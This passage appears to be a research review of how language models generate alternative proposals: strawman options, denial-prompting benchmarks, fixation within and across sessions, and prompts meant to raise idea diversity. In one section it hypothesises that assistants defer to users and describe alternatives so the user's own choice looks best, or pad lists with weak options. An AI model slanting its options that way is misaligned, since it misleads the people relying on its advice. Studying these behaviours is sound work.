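Language models now write such records, so researchers could check how strong the rejected options are, but the available studies measure other things. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models, the newest from 2024, on 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub. The models had to give the reasons behind the decision people had reached. They produced between 63% and 72% of the arguments human experts gave. Of the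 arguments the experts hadn't mentioned, about two thirds were helpful and at most 3.2% potentially misleading. All of these arguments concern the chosen decision, so the test wouldn't penalize a model that made an excellent case for PostgreSQL and added a dummy alternative.

The newer studies have a similar limit. *Context Matters* (2026), which tests how much of a project's history a model needs, describes a record as containing the context, the decision and its consequences, with no separate place for rejected options. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-5 and other models against records by professional architects, in which the median decision was 73 tokens (roughly 58 words). A decision that short has little room to treat any rejected option fairly, and a model that imitates such records well will be just as brief.

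*The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (Jackson, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of records written with models. One concluded that people have to review the records, and the other found that key data was missing. In the paper's own experiment, 18 pairs of software professionals had up to 90 minutes to design a bicycle parking app, with optional access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They examined the model's answers critically, but anchoring early in the session sometimes cut their exploration short. Some partners sent similar prompts to separate copies of the model to compare the answers. This might expose a thin option if the second copy described the same idea better.

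### Forbidding one technique after another

Proposals can also become weak because the request rules out everything that works. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, studied a strict form of such a request, which they call denial prompting. They used it to build NeoCoder, a set of 199 problems from the easiest level of the programming contest site Codeforces, each with a growing list of bans. The procedure works like this:

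1. GPT-4 writes a program that solves the problem, with instructions to respect all the bans so far.
2. In a separate request, GPT-4 lists the techniques in that program, such as a for loop, recursion or sorting.
3. The procedure picks one of these techniques at random, skipping any that are already on the list, and adds a ban on it to the problem.

The cycle runs five times. The second step sometimes yields nothing new, so only 97 problems had five different bans. Lu and colleagues then gave eight models, including GPT-4 itself, the problems with zero to five bans.

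Their score, NeoGauge, rewards a program only if it is correct, respects the bans and contains something unfamiliar. For n programs written under the same number of bans, it is:

NeoGauge = (1/n) × [c₁b₁(u₁/k₁) + c₂b₂(u₂/k₂) + … + cₙbₙ(uₙ/kₙ)]

Here cᵢ is 1 if program i passes all the tests, and bᵢ is 1 if it complies with every ban; each is 0 otherwise. The program contains kᵢ techniques, uᵢ of which appear in none of the 30 human solutions collected for that problem.

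Suppose a model writes three programs. The first is correct, respects the bans and uses four techniques, one of them unfamiliar, so it contributes 1/4. The second is correct but breaks a ban, so it contributes nothing. The third respects the bans but fails a test, so it also contributes nothing, even if two of its three techniques are unfamiliar. The model's NeoGauge score is the average, 0.25/3, or about 8%.

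GPT-4's results were as follows:

| Bans | Correct | Respects all bans | Unfamiliar techniques | NeoGauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 100% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 26.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 15.3% | 0.0% |

The first ban made unfamiliar techniques more common and raised the combined score from 1.0% to 1.4%. With further bans, the programs grew slightly more unusual, but fewer and fewer of them worked. With five bans, about two of the 97 programs were correct and about 14 avoided the banned techniques, but none did both. Similarly, an agent in one of the machine-learning contests produced a very novel solution that scored close to zero.

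These figures show what can happen when someone forces a model to be different, but they don't show strawmen. Each program was a complete attempt, with no rival solution beside it to look better by comparison. Running the tests also easily exposes a failed program, whereas a strawman works on a reader who doesn't test it. Lu and colleagues didn't check that every problem could still be solved under its bans, so in some cases there may have been no stronger program to write.

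The bans also often fail to rule out the main idea. Hou and colleagues reproduce a problem in which an even number of integers must be paired up as points so that a path through all the points is as short as possible, counting only horizontal and vertical steps. A good method is to sort the numbers, then use the smaller half as horizontal coordinates and the larger half as vertical ones. With 1, 2, 8 and 9, this gives the points (1, 8) and (2, 9), which are 2 steps apart. The points (1, 2) and (8, 9) would be 14 steps apart.

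The five bans for this problem cover for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples (small groups of values). A program that replaces a loop with recursion is still a variant under the working definition. Only the ban on sorting affects the solution's main idea, and it may be impossible to satisfy. A program could repeatedly remove the smallest remaining number, but a strict judge would count that as sorting.

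The GPT-4 in these tests was a November 2023 preview version, which the researchers used until April 2024. It solved only 16% of the problems even without bans, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. In 2025, Hou and colleagues repeated the five-ban test on 17 newer models. Fourteen of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, never wrote a correct program that respected the bans. The other three did so about 1% of the time, or on roughly one problem each. Scores this low may reflect a flaw in the bans rather than in the models.

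*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by adding a ban only if a model could still solve the problem under it within a few attempts. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, then solved just under 60% of the problems on its first try. So in some of the failures a better answer was within reach, at least for a model that gets feedback and can revise. Experts found about one in ten problems faulty in a sample from the whole benchmark. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models wrote more correct programs, but these stayed closer to the usual solution. Letting a model reason first helped when there were bans to work around.

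Making a model's programs more unusual hasn't reliably made more of them work. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) had five models question and revise their own draft programs for NeoCoder, a benchmark that bans certain programming techniques. The share of unfamiliar techniques rose for most of the models, by up to about an eighth of its previous value, but the share of programs that were correct and obeyed the bans hardly changed.

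A developer could accidentally create the same difficulty by ruling out caching, prebuilt pages and changes to the queries, since the remaining ideas may all be poor. It helps to check whether the request left room for anything better before calling one of them a strawman.

### Rejected options in research papers

Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants offer strawmen when a user asks for an alternative. The closest measurement is in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), which looked at "rather than" in research papers on language technology because the phrase names an option and rejects it. The phrase appeared about 0.13 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026, many of them probably written with AI. A version of GPT-6 that wrote papers from real titles and abstracts used it about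 twice per 1,000 words, while GPT-4o used it no more often than the 2019 papers did.

Two researchers read 1,000 of these sentences without knowing which group of papers each came from. They found almost none of the sentences from 2019 annoying, but about one in ten of those from 2026. Four people then judged whether the rejected option in 121 of the newer sentences was a straw man, meaning something that no competent researcher would seriously defend. They didn't know which sentences had annoyed anyone. The rejected option was a straw man more often in the annoying sentences than in the others.

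This is some evidence that the rejected options in AI-assisted writing are sometimes too weak to be worth rejecting, and that readers react to such options. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the 121 sentences partly for being annoying. The instructions for the first task also illustrated "annoying" with a sentence that rejected an option nobody would choose, which may have made the readers look for such cases. The four coders found straw men hard to judge, even with a written definition and only one phrase to consider. A full website proposal would probably be harder to judge.

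A rejected phrase is also very different from a requested proposal. Models can write good options when asked directly for new ones. Choi and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas with two options and asked for a compromise between them and for an alternative that changed the terms of the conflict. Evaluators compared the results with alternatives written by people who held or were studying for graduate degrees. Each figure in the table is the average share of comparisons that an author's alternatives won against those of the other three authors.

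| Author | Compromise: overall | Compromise: feasibility | Changed terms: overall | Changed terms: feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 33% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 68% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57% | 60% | 54% | 34% |

The models' alternatives were serious competitors. GPT-5's attempts to change the terms of the conflict did best overall but were no more feasible than people's. A developer who received proposals like these might face options that look better than they are, which is the opposite of the problem with strawmen.

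The models had an easier task than the developer's assistant in that neither of the original options belonged to the user and the prompt explained what a good alternative had to do. The alternatives were also limited to about 25 words, so no option could win by being more detailed.

### Why an assistant might offer strawmen

With no measured rate to explain, the possible causes are only hypotheses, but each makes a prediction that someone could test.

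An assistant may include weak options just to reach the number requested. A developer who asks for three approaches usually gets three, even if the model can produce only one good one. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, in *Wait, that's not an option*, found something comparable with multiple-choice questions that had no valid answer. Post-trained models often picked an invalid answer, while base models, especially the larger ones, were better at declining. Both behaviors may come from treating the form of a request as binding, though choosing a wrong answer isn't the same as writing a weak proposal. If so, asking for "up to three" approaches should produce fewer strawmen than asking for three, and the last proposal in a list should tend to be the weakest.

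Another possible cause is that the model has more detail about the cache than about the new ideas. The developer's code specifies the cache completely, while each new idea gets one paragraph in a reply that covers three. A new idea may then look weak even if the model has no bias towards the cache. If this is the cause, giving each idea its own conversation should remove most of the strawmen, and it shouldn't matter whose code the model has seen.

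Deference to the user may be one cause of weak alternatives. Sharma and others, cited by Zamaraeva and colleagues, found that people who rate answers, and the reward models trained on such ratings, favour answers that match the user's views. A model trained this way might describe the alternatives so that the developer's own choice looks best. There is also evidence that models give too much weight to whatever is already in place. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested eight models on a game in which they could accept a preselected option at the start or play on to find a better one. Most of them, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, accepted it more often than people did, whether or not it was the best option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted it less often than people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro never accepted it at the start unless the prompt contained examples of human play.

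A preselected option in a game isn't a user's own work, though, and it is unclear how a deferential model would respond to the developer's request. The developer wrote the cache but has also asked for something else, so pleasing the developer could just as well mean criticizing the cache. An experiment could present the same code as the developer's own, as a colleague's, or as code the developer wants to get rid of. If the quality of the alternatives changed with the label, deference would be a likely reason.

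Assistants may also offer weak alternatives out of stylistic habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters and open reward models favour text that contains "rather than". They suggest that the phrase makes a single answer look careful, and that a rater who sees one pair of answers at a time can't notice how tiresome it becomes over a whole text. A weak alternative next to a recommendation could win raters' approval in the same way. However, in the one open model whose training stages they compared, Tülu 3 8B, the phrase was no more common after preference tuning and reinforcement learning than before. They therefore suspect that the habit comes from the data used to train commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect. If weak alternatives are a similar habit, they should also appear when the developer shows no code, and they should make the model's own recommendation look good.

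Finally, models may have learned the practice from people. If dummy alternatives are common enough in decision records for architects to have a name for them, some are probably in the training data. A model would then offer more of them when asked for a formal decision record than when asked for a plain list of ideas. A base model should show the same pattern, since it would have learned it before post-training.

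## Fixation within a conversation, and prompts that loosen it

Between-session diversity is low when ten developers with slow online shops each ask an assistant for one idea and all ten are told to add a cache. Within-session diversity is low when one developer asks for ten ideas and all ten are caches. In the two experiments of *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia found that a prompt that solves one of these problems can leave the other unchanged or even make it worse.

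Deng and colleagues explain the difference by how people and models hold knowledge. Asked to invent a fitness product, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows migrating birds, while a software engineer might turn workouts into a game. Their first ideas differ because each knows only a small part of what humanity knows. A model has learned from the writing of both, but every new session draws on the same mix of knowledge, so first ideas tend to be similar across sessions. People and models can both then get stuck near their early ideas. The researchers therefore compared first ideas across sessions and separately measured how quickly each session reached new categories of idea.

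### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

The first experiment compared 99 people with 99 sessions of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers recruited 121 people online but excluded those who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, because they might have been consulting an AI. Each person proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, and could see their earlier ideas. The model did the same, with each request including all its earlier ideas from that session.

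In two more groups of 99 sessions, the model received a persona, a description of someone whose point of view it should take. The ordinary personas were a random sample from a public collection of more than 200,000 and included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist. The creative personas were mostly founders and leaders of fitness companies.

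In the table, a combination is one mix of fitness type, psychological need and product form. The column for first ideas gives the average number of the 28 categories that ten randomly chosen participants covered with their first ideas alone.

| Group | Combinations in all 990 ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.020 |
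| Model, no persona | 89 | 8.7 | 1.023 |
| Model, creative personas | 164 | 12.3 | 0.985 |
| Model, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.875 |

People covered more than twice as many combinations as the model without a persona, but both added new categories at almost exactly the same rate. The gap was already there in the first ideas. One person brainstorming alone repeats ideas about as much as GPT-4o does in one session, but ideas from a hundred people overlap far less than ideas from a hundred sessions.

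Deng and colleagues call the slow rate fixation because it is only about a third of the maximum of 3. Their figures also allow a rough check of whether earlier ideas limited the model's range. One idea covers three categories, and nine more at about one new category each bring a session to roughly 12. The first ideas of ten separate sessions covered only 8.7 categories. GPT-4o therefore ranged more widely when its earlier ideas were in the conversation than when it started afresh, which agrees with what Troshin and Fokkens found. The reverse was true for people, with ten strangers' first ideas covering 14.3 categories and one person's ten ideas covering about 12. The model's earlier ideas may still have pulled later ones towards them, but if so, its tendency to avoid repetition was stronger.

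The ordinary personas brought the model level with people on combinations by moving the starting points apart, although in random groups of ten it stayed slightly behind (57 combinations to 59). But within a session they made the model more repetitive, and the rate fell from 1.023 to 0.875. A persona stays in the context from the first idea to the last, so a model playing a retired politician that begins with a walking club for library visitors may still be proposing ideas about libraries at the tenth. The developer's cache code also stays in the context throughout, although it comes with no instruction to adopt a point of view.

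Creative personas varied the starting points less, perhaps because texts often mention famous founders together and the model associates them with similar things. Temperature had very little effect: raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 the output was often garbled.

### Titles first, then a revision

The second experiment tested a prompt that separates finding ideas from describing them. The model first lists ten short titles, then revises them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then writes a sentence about each. Deng and colleagues expected an improvement because a title contains few words that could influence the next idea, and because the instruction to differ counteracts the preference for typical answers.

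People did a similar task. They wrote ten short summaries on one page of a survey, then saw the summaries again and revised them. The researchers kept 83 of the 100 responses and compared them with 83 sessions from each of the other groups.

| Group | Combinations, ordinary procedure | Combinations, titles and revision | New categories per idea, ordinary procedure | New categories per idea, titles and revision |
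|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 | 1.020 | 1.035 |
| Model, no persona | 85 | 152 | 1.023 | 1.354 |
| Model, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 | 0.875 | 1.067 |

The revision helped the model but not people. When it was used with ordinary personas, the model produced 240 combinations, 22% more than people did under the ordinary procedure. The personas varied the starting points, and the revision kept the ideas changing within each session.

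People's lack of improvement fits the older evidence that instructions rarely reduce designers' fixation on an example. But the survey may also have encouraged people to keep their ideas. Its instructions allowed them to add detail to an idea that already felt unique, and it required at least 75 characters for each idea. Someone who had written "pickleball" could meet that requirement by describing pickleball.

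The model's result has a more serious weakness. The model wrote all ten ideas in one reply in the revision condition, but one at a time over ten requests in the ordinary procedure. The higher rate could come from the revision, from the short titles or from handling the whole list as one task. In an appendix, Deng and colleagues checked this by asking the model to revise the ten finished ideas from each session of the first experiment to be bolder and more different. The rate then rose only from 1.023 to 1.105, about a quarter of the original gain. For the sessions with ordinary personas, it rose from 0.875 to 0.930, which was not statistically significant.

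The check doesn't show where the rest of the gain came from, because it also removed the short titles, and the model had to revise full sentences it had already written. Another condition, with ten ideas in one reply and no revision, would have separated the effects.

The check may be more informative for the developer than the main experiment, because the cache is already in the conversation as finished code, not as a short title, and the developer is asking the assistant to move away from it. In the check, the model moved only a little from finished ideas. But those ideas were its own, and it was told to revise them, which may have encouraged it to keep something of each.

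Neither experiment measured the quality of the ideas. A prompt for bolder ideas could raise the number of categories by adding strawmen, which would count the same as serious proposals.

### Newer models start closer together

Deng and colleagues repeated both experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used in August 2026 at low reasoning effort. The order of the main results stayed the same. Responses were least varied without a persona and most varied with personas and a revision.

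| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in ten first ideas (people: 14.3) | 8.7 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| New categories per idea, no persona (people: 1.020) | 1.023 | 0.895 | 0.992 |
| The same, with ordinary personas | 0.875 | 0.680 | 0.816 |
| The same, with titles and revision | 1.354 | 1.204 | 1.410 |
| The same, with both | 1.067 | 0.995 | 1.215 |

The first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered only 4.2 categories. Since a single idea covers three, most of the sessions must have opened with nearly the same kind of product. Within a session, the model explored about as quickly as GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that recent post-training, which emphasises reliability and following instructions, draws models towards one opening idea. They didn't test this, and higher reasoning effort might have given different results.

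If the same holds for slow websites, a developer who opens ten sessions and reads one proposal in each will see less variety than one who asks for ten proposals in a single session. The revision prompt doesn't reliably make first ideas more varied. It made them slightly more varied for GPT-4o, but for Gemini it reduced them from 9.1 categories to 7.1.

### Short instructions and elaborate methods

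*IDEAFix*, by Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, tested 25 prompts on many tasks, whereas the experiments with fitness products tested only a few prompts on one task. Its 81 design briefs cover products, services, strategies and procedures, such as an irrigation system, buying a train ticket online and promoting diversity in a university. Eleven came from older research on creativity, including one about keeping an egg from breaking in a fall. Each brief appeared once in its plain form and six times with an added adjective, for a total of 567 versions. The adjectives were traditional, atypical or surprising for that brief, with one positive and one negative adjective of each kind.

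Two of the prompts were controls that just asked for many diverse and creative solutions. Nineteen guided the model through the steps of an established method, such as brainstorming, design thinking (which starts from users' needs) or TRIZ (an engineering method for resolving conflicts between requirements). The last four were written for language models and told them to avoid the easiest path. One added only the sentence "let's go outside conventional categories of ideas" to the control prompt. Another asked the model to go beyond obvious answers and include wild, futuristic or playful ideas.

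GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B each answered every prompt three times. The researchers used embeddings to measure novelty as an idea's distance from the nearest idea that the control prompts had produced, and diversity as its distance from the nearest other idea in the same list. The table shows the two controls and, for several kinds of prompt, the one that scored best on at least one measure.

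| Prompt | Ideas per list | Diversity | Average novelty | Novelty of the top five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 24.2 | 0.433 | 0.468 | 0.586 |
| Control 2 | 19.2 | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.571 |
| Best prompt written for models | 23.6 | 0.460 | 0.525 | 0.633 |
| Best brainstorming prompt | 30.3 | 0.438 | 0.498 | 0.616 |
| Best TRIZ prompt | 9.3 | 0.465 | 0.542 | 0.597 |
| Best C-K prompt (a theory of concepts and knowledge) | 10.1 | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.555 |

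Carichon and colleagues conclude that short instructions to leave the usual categories tend to beat elaborate methods. That is true for the five most novel ideas in each list, but a TRIZ prompt did best on average novelty and a C-K prompt did best on diversity. List length partly explains these differences. The five most novel of 24 ideas will usually be more unusual than the five most novel of nine. Long lists also score lower on this kind of diversity, because each added idea may closely resemble another in the list.

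The fairest comparison is between the best prompt for models and the first control, since their lists were about equally long. The prompt raised the novelty of the top five from 0.586 to 0.633 and average novelty from 0.468 to 0.525. These gains are modest, but the change takes very little effort. They may somewhat overstate the difference, because the reference ideas came from the control prompts. No person rated the ideas, and a request for wild and futuristic solutions will move the embeddings even if nobody could build the result.

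All five models scored lower on novelty and diversity on the eleven briefs from older research than on the whole collection, although most of them listed more ideas. Solutions to those eleven briefs are easy to find online. Fixes for slow database queries are at least as well documented as ways to protect a falling egg, so the developer should also expect less novel and less varied ideas.

Better prompts didn't make the models very different from one another. When the researchers compared the answers against the ideas of all five models, the answers were similar, and the most frequent words in every model's ideas related to digital technology. A developer might therefore get a more unusual list from one assistant, only to get much the same list from another.

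### Matching remedies to causes

*Innovating with Generative AI*, by De Freitas, Toubia and others, draws on Deng and colleagues' experiments to recommend titles and revision when a session has become repetitive, and personas when separate sessions resemble one another. The developer's existing cache code may also be a problem, but neither experiment put it in the context. The following table adds other remedies and shows how far anyone has tested them with an existing solution in the context.

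| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | Tested with a user's solution in the context? |
|---|---|---|
| New session that never sees the solution | The shown solution | There seems to be no test that compares the two |
| State the problem abstractly first | The shown solution | Only as one feature of a larger tool |
| Name the usual categories and leave them | Preference for typical answers | No |
| Short titles, then a revision | The model's own earlier ideas | No, only with the model's own ideas |
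| Personas | Sessions that start alike | No |
| Several models | One model's preferences | Yes, in mathematics, but not against repeated answers from one model |
| Many answers with probabilities | Preference for typical answers | No |
| Random choice among options | Preference for typical answers | No |

A new session is the only remedy in the table that removes the cache code entirely. It also removes everything else in the conversation, such as the talk of office chairs that may have anchored ChatGPT in Chen and colleagues' study. The developer would have to describe the shop without describing the cache: product pages need a price, stock and description, every visit now triggers several queries, and prices may change during the day. But if the developer leaves out too much, such as the fact that customers have personal prices, the assistant may propose pages that the shop can't use.

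In a new session, the assistant still has any preference it learned in training, so it makes sense to ask for a list of ideas rather than one. The developer could then bring the best proposals back to the original conversation, where the assistant can compare them with the code.

### Stating the problem before solving it

The developer could use abstraction within the same conversation by asking the assistant to describe what the cache achieves, without saying how, and then to solve that problem. "The page shows current product data quickly" allows a combined query, but "the page gets stored data quickly" rules one out by assuming stored data. If the code is still in the assistant's context, its description may also assume a cache, so the developer should read the description before asking for a solution.

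The nearest experimental evidence comes from a different task. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) examines models that are given a question and its answer and must write reasoning that leads to that answer. Telling a model to suppress the answer tied its reasoning more closely to it. The paper compares this to people trying not to think of a white bear, because a model that must avoid an answer has to keep checking for it. Giving the model an abstract plan of the structure to follow weakened the tie. But the model was still supposed to reach the given answer, whereas the developer wants a different solution.

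A related method varies the plan before the assistant writes the full answer. In the version that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes, one request produces a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, well above the usual setting, and a second request turns the plan into a full answer at the default temperature, which protects the details. For the slow page, one plan might be "do the work when the data changes". The developer could discard any plan that amounts to a cache before the assistant writes any code. If the first request mentions the cache, though, the plans may lean towards it too.

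### Leaving a category without naming it

Deng and colleagues remark that models seem immune to the white bear problem, since the instruction to differ worked on models but not on people. This claim is broader than their evidence, because their prompt only asked the model to make its ideas different from one another and never named an idea to avoid.

Results are less reassuring when the prompt names what to avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 prompts in which a model had to answer without the obvious word, for example by giving the capital of France without writing "Paris". Models often wrote the word anyway. The instruction clearly lowered the word's probability when models succeeded, but lowered it much less or not at all when they failed. Mann and colleagues, who measured a similar rebound, suggest that an instruction to focus on something else may be more robust than a prohibition.

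A ban on "Paris" is unusually hard to follow because there is only one correct answer. The slow page has several possible solutions, so a model that may not propose a cache can propose something else. The developer can make this easier by giving a direction, such as "propose changes to the queries themselves" or "propose ways to do the work before anyone visits". Those instructions require knowledge that the developer may lack. The developer can instead use a more general prompt, asking the assistant to list the main categories of solution, mark the one that the existing code belongs to, and propose something from each of the others. *IDEAFix* supports the general idea of leaving familiar categories, but its prompts contained no existing solution, so the marking step remains untested.

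### Other people and other models

The developer needs to choose personas with some care. Random ones worked well for fitness products because almost anyone might want to exercise, but an ink chemist probably has little to say about database queries. Deng and colleagues advise firms to write personas that lead sessions to different parts of the problem, and to judge the set by how much the first ideas differ. The shop's personas might be a database administrator, someone who builds the visible part of websites, and the person who decides what a product page must show. The last might ask whether the page needs to show the stock level at all.

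Each persona should have its own session, because a persona narrows the range of ideas in its session. For example, a database administrator persona may offer three solutions in one reply that are all ways to rewrite a query. De Freitas and colleagues also suggest asking how an uninformed outsider would approach the problem, to get around the habits of a field. But an outsider's proposal is more likely to need checking.

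The evidence on whether using several models produces more varied ideas is mixed. The five models in *IDEAFix* gave similar ideas, while those in the CreativeMath test, which were shown existing solutions, often found new solutions that differed from one another. The measures may partly explain this, since *IDEAFix* used embeddings, which respond to shared wording, and the CreativeMath judges compared mathematical methods. Neither study compared several models with the same number of attempts by one model, so a developer with a single subscription can't tell from them whether adding other models would help more than asking the same one again.

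### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling is a prompt that asks for several answers together with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five jokes about coffee. A model asked for one joke tends to tell its most typical one, so asking for five with probabilities makes it write down less typical ones too. A program can then pick one at random, weighted by those probabilities. For the slow page, the model might give the cache 0.6, prebuilt pages 0.2, a combined query 0.15 and a faster server 0.05. The model writes these numbers as text, so they needn't match the probabilities it uses to choose its words.

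The benefit of verbalized sampling may come mainly from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions that have many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities after the plain request and 87% when it also had to state probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. A developer who already asks for several approaches would therefore gain little by also asking for probabilities.

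Such prompts may also work poorly when the context is full of other material. *DIVERGE* (2026) studied models that answer open-ended questions from documents found by a search, and reports that simply adding diversity prompts gave unsatisfactory results. Like the cache code, search results supply the model with ready-made content, though they aren't a solution the user wants to leave behind.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) changes the model itself, restoring some of its layers to their state before post-training. This makes less typical correct answers more likely. Adding verbalized sampling still helped, because the prompt brings out more of the model's available answers, while restoring layers changes which answers are available. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most users of commercial assistants don't have.

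### Borrowed randomness

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) introduces a prompt that makes a model's choices less predictable without changing its temperature. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and use it to pick its answer. Suppose the model has numbered four options: 0 for a cache, 1 for prebuilt pages, 2 for a combined query and 3 for a faster server. It writes the string "k7Q", whose characters have the standard codes 107, 55 and 81. These add up to 243, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the model describes the faster server. In another session, the model writes a different string and may pick the combined query.

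The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered each of the 100 hand-picked questions in NoveltyBench eight times. With a plain request for diversity, it gave an average of 4.7 distinct answers per question. The average was 5.6 with either rephrased questions or a higher temperature, and 6.2 with the random string. The random string's utility score, which also counts quality, was 5.9, slightly below the 6.0 for the higher temperature. Misaki and Akiba found that small models, typically those with fewer than 8 billion parameters, may fail to carry out the random-string procedure.

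The string decides only which option the model picks, and the model still generates the options. If the cache code has led it to list four kinds of cache, the developer will still get a cache when it picks one at random. For questions about creative writing, the model more often used the string to fill in separate parts of an answer. This could mix elements in new ways, but it could also produce unworkable designs.

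Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made open models reason in one of 14 languages other than English before answering in English. They did this by inserting a translated opening phrase into the reasoning. When Qwen3-8B answered each question fifteen times, the share of distinct answers rose from 29% with English reasoning to an average of 36% with the other languages, and to 41% with Hebrew. Quality fell by only about one point out of 100. Mixing languages across answers increased variety further. Both methods target similarity between answers from separate sessions, and neither was tested on moving a model away from an existing solution. Most chat users also can't insert text into a model's reasoning.

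### Refinements and alternatives side by side

A developer who asks for something different may still want to know how to improve the cache. *FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that prompts a model for both. The user selects an idea, which can be their own, and the system lists three of its weaknesses. The user picks one and receives three possible solutions. To reduce fixation, the hidden prompt instructs the model to include refinements of the selected idea and more distinct alternatives.

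One weakness of the cache is that customers may see an old price for up to an hour. An assistant could suggest a refinement, such as deleting the stored record whenever a price changes, and an alternative, such as combining the queries so that the shop doesn't need a cache. Both proposals address the same weakness, and a developer who sees them side by side is less likely to mistake a new expiry time for a new approach.

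The interface also has a "Similar" button that suggests broader categories for an idea. In the paper's example, someone who wants to clean laundry with less water is considering a lemon spray. The button suggests the category of cleaning only the dirty parts of the clothes, which leads the user to the idea of a pen that applies cleaner to stains.

Twenty designers and engineers spent half an hour on each of two problems, using FlexMind for one and ChatGPT for the other. Both tools ran on the same underlying model. Experts who didn't know which tool had produced an idea rated the FlexMind ideas higher (3.18 out of 5, against 2.59 for ChatGPT), and 17 of the 20 participants did better with FlexMind. Participants saw about 63 solutions with FlexMind and 18 with ChatGPT, but developed about the same number of separate themes (5.6 and 6.0). With FlexMind, they followed each theme further and compared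 more options within it.

The study compared whole tools, so it can't show what the mixed request contributed. FlexMind also gave people 50 starting ideas in ten categories and kept their work visible as a tree. Yang and colleagues didn't report how many of the proposed solutions refined the selected idea and how many really departed from it, which is the figure needed to answer the developer's question.

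The 20 participants found abstraction the least useful feature, rating the "Similar" button 3.7 out of 5. Several couldn't see how the broader categories related to their original idea, and some made up for this by adding more specific ideas of their own underneath. Six senior practitioners who used FlexMind on their own projects rated the button 4.3, perhaps because they knew their subject well enough to turn a vague category into something concrete. A developer who has never heard of prebuilt pages may get little from the advice to "move the work to another time" unless the assistant adds an example.
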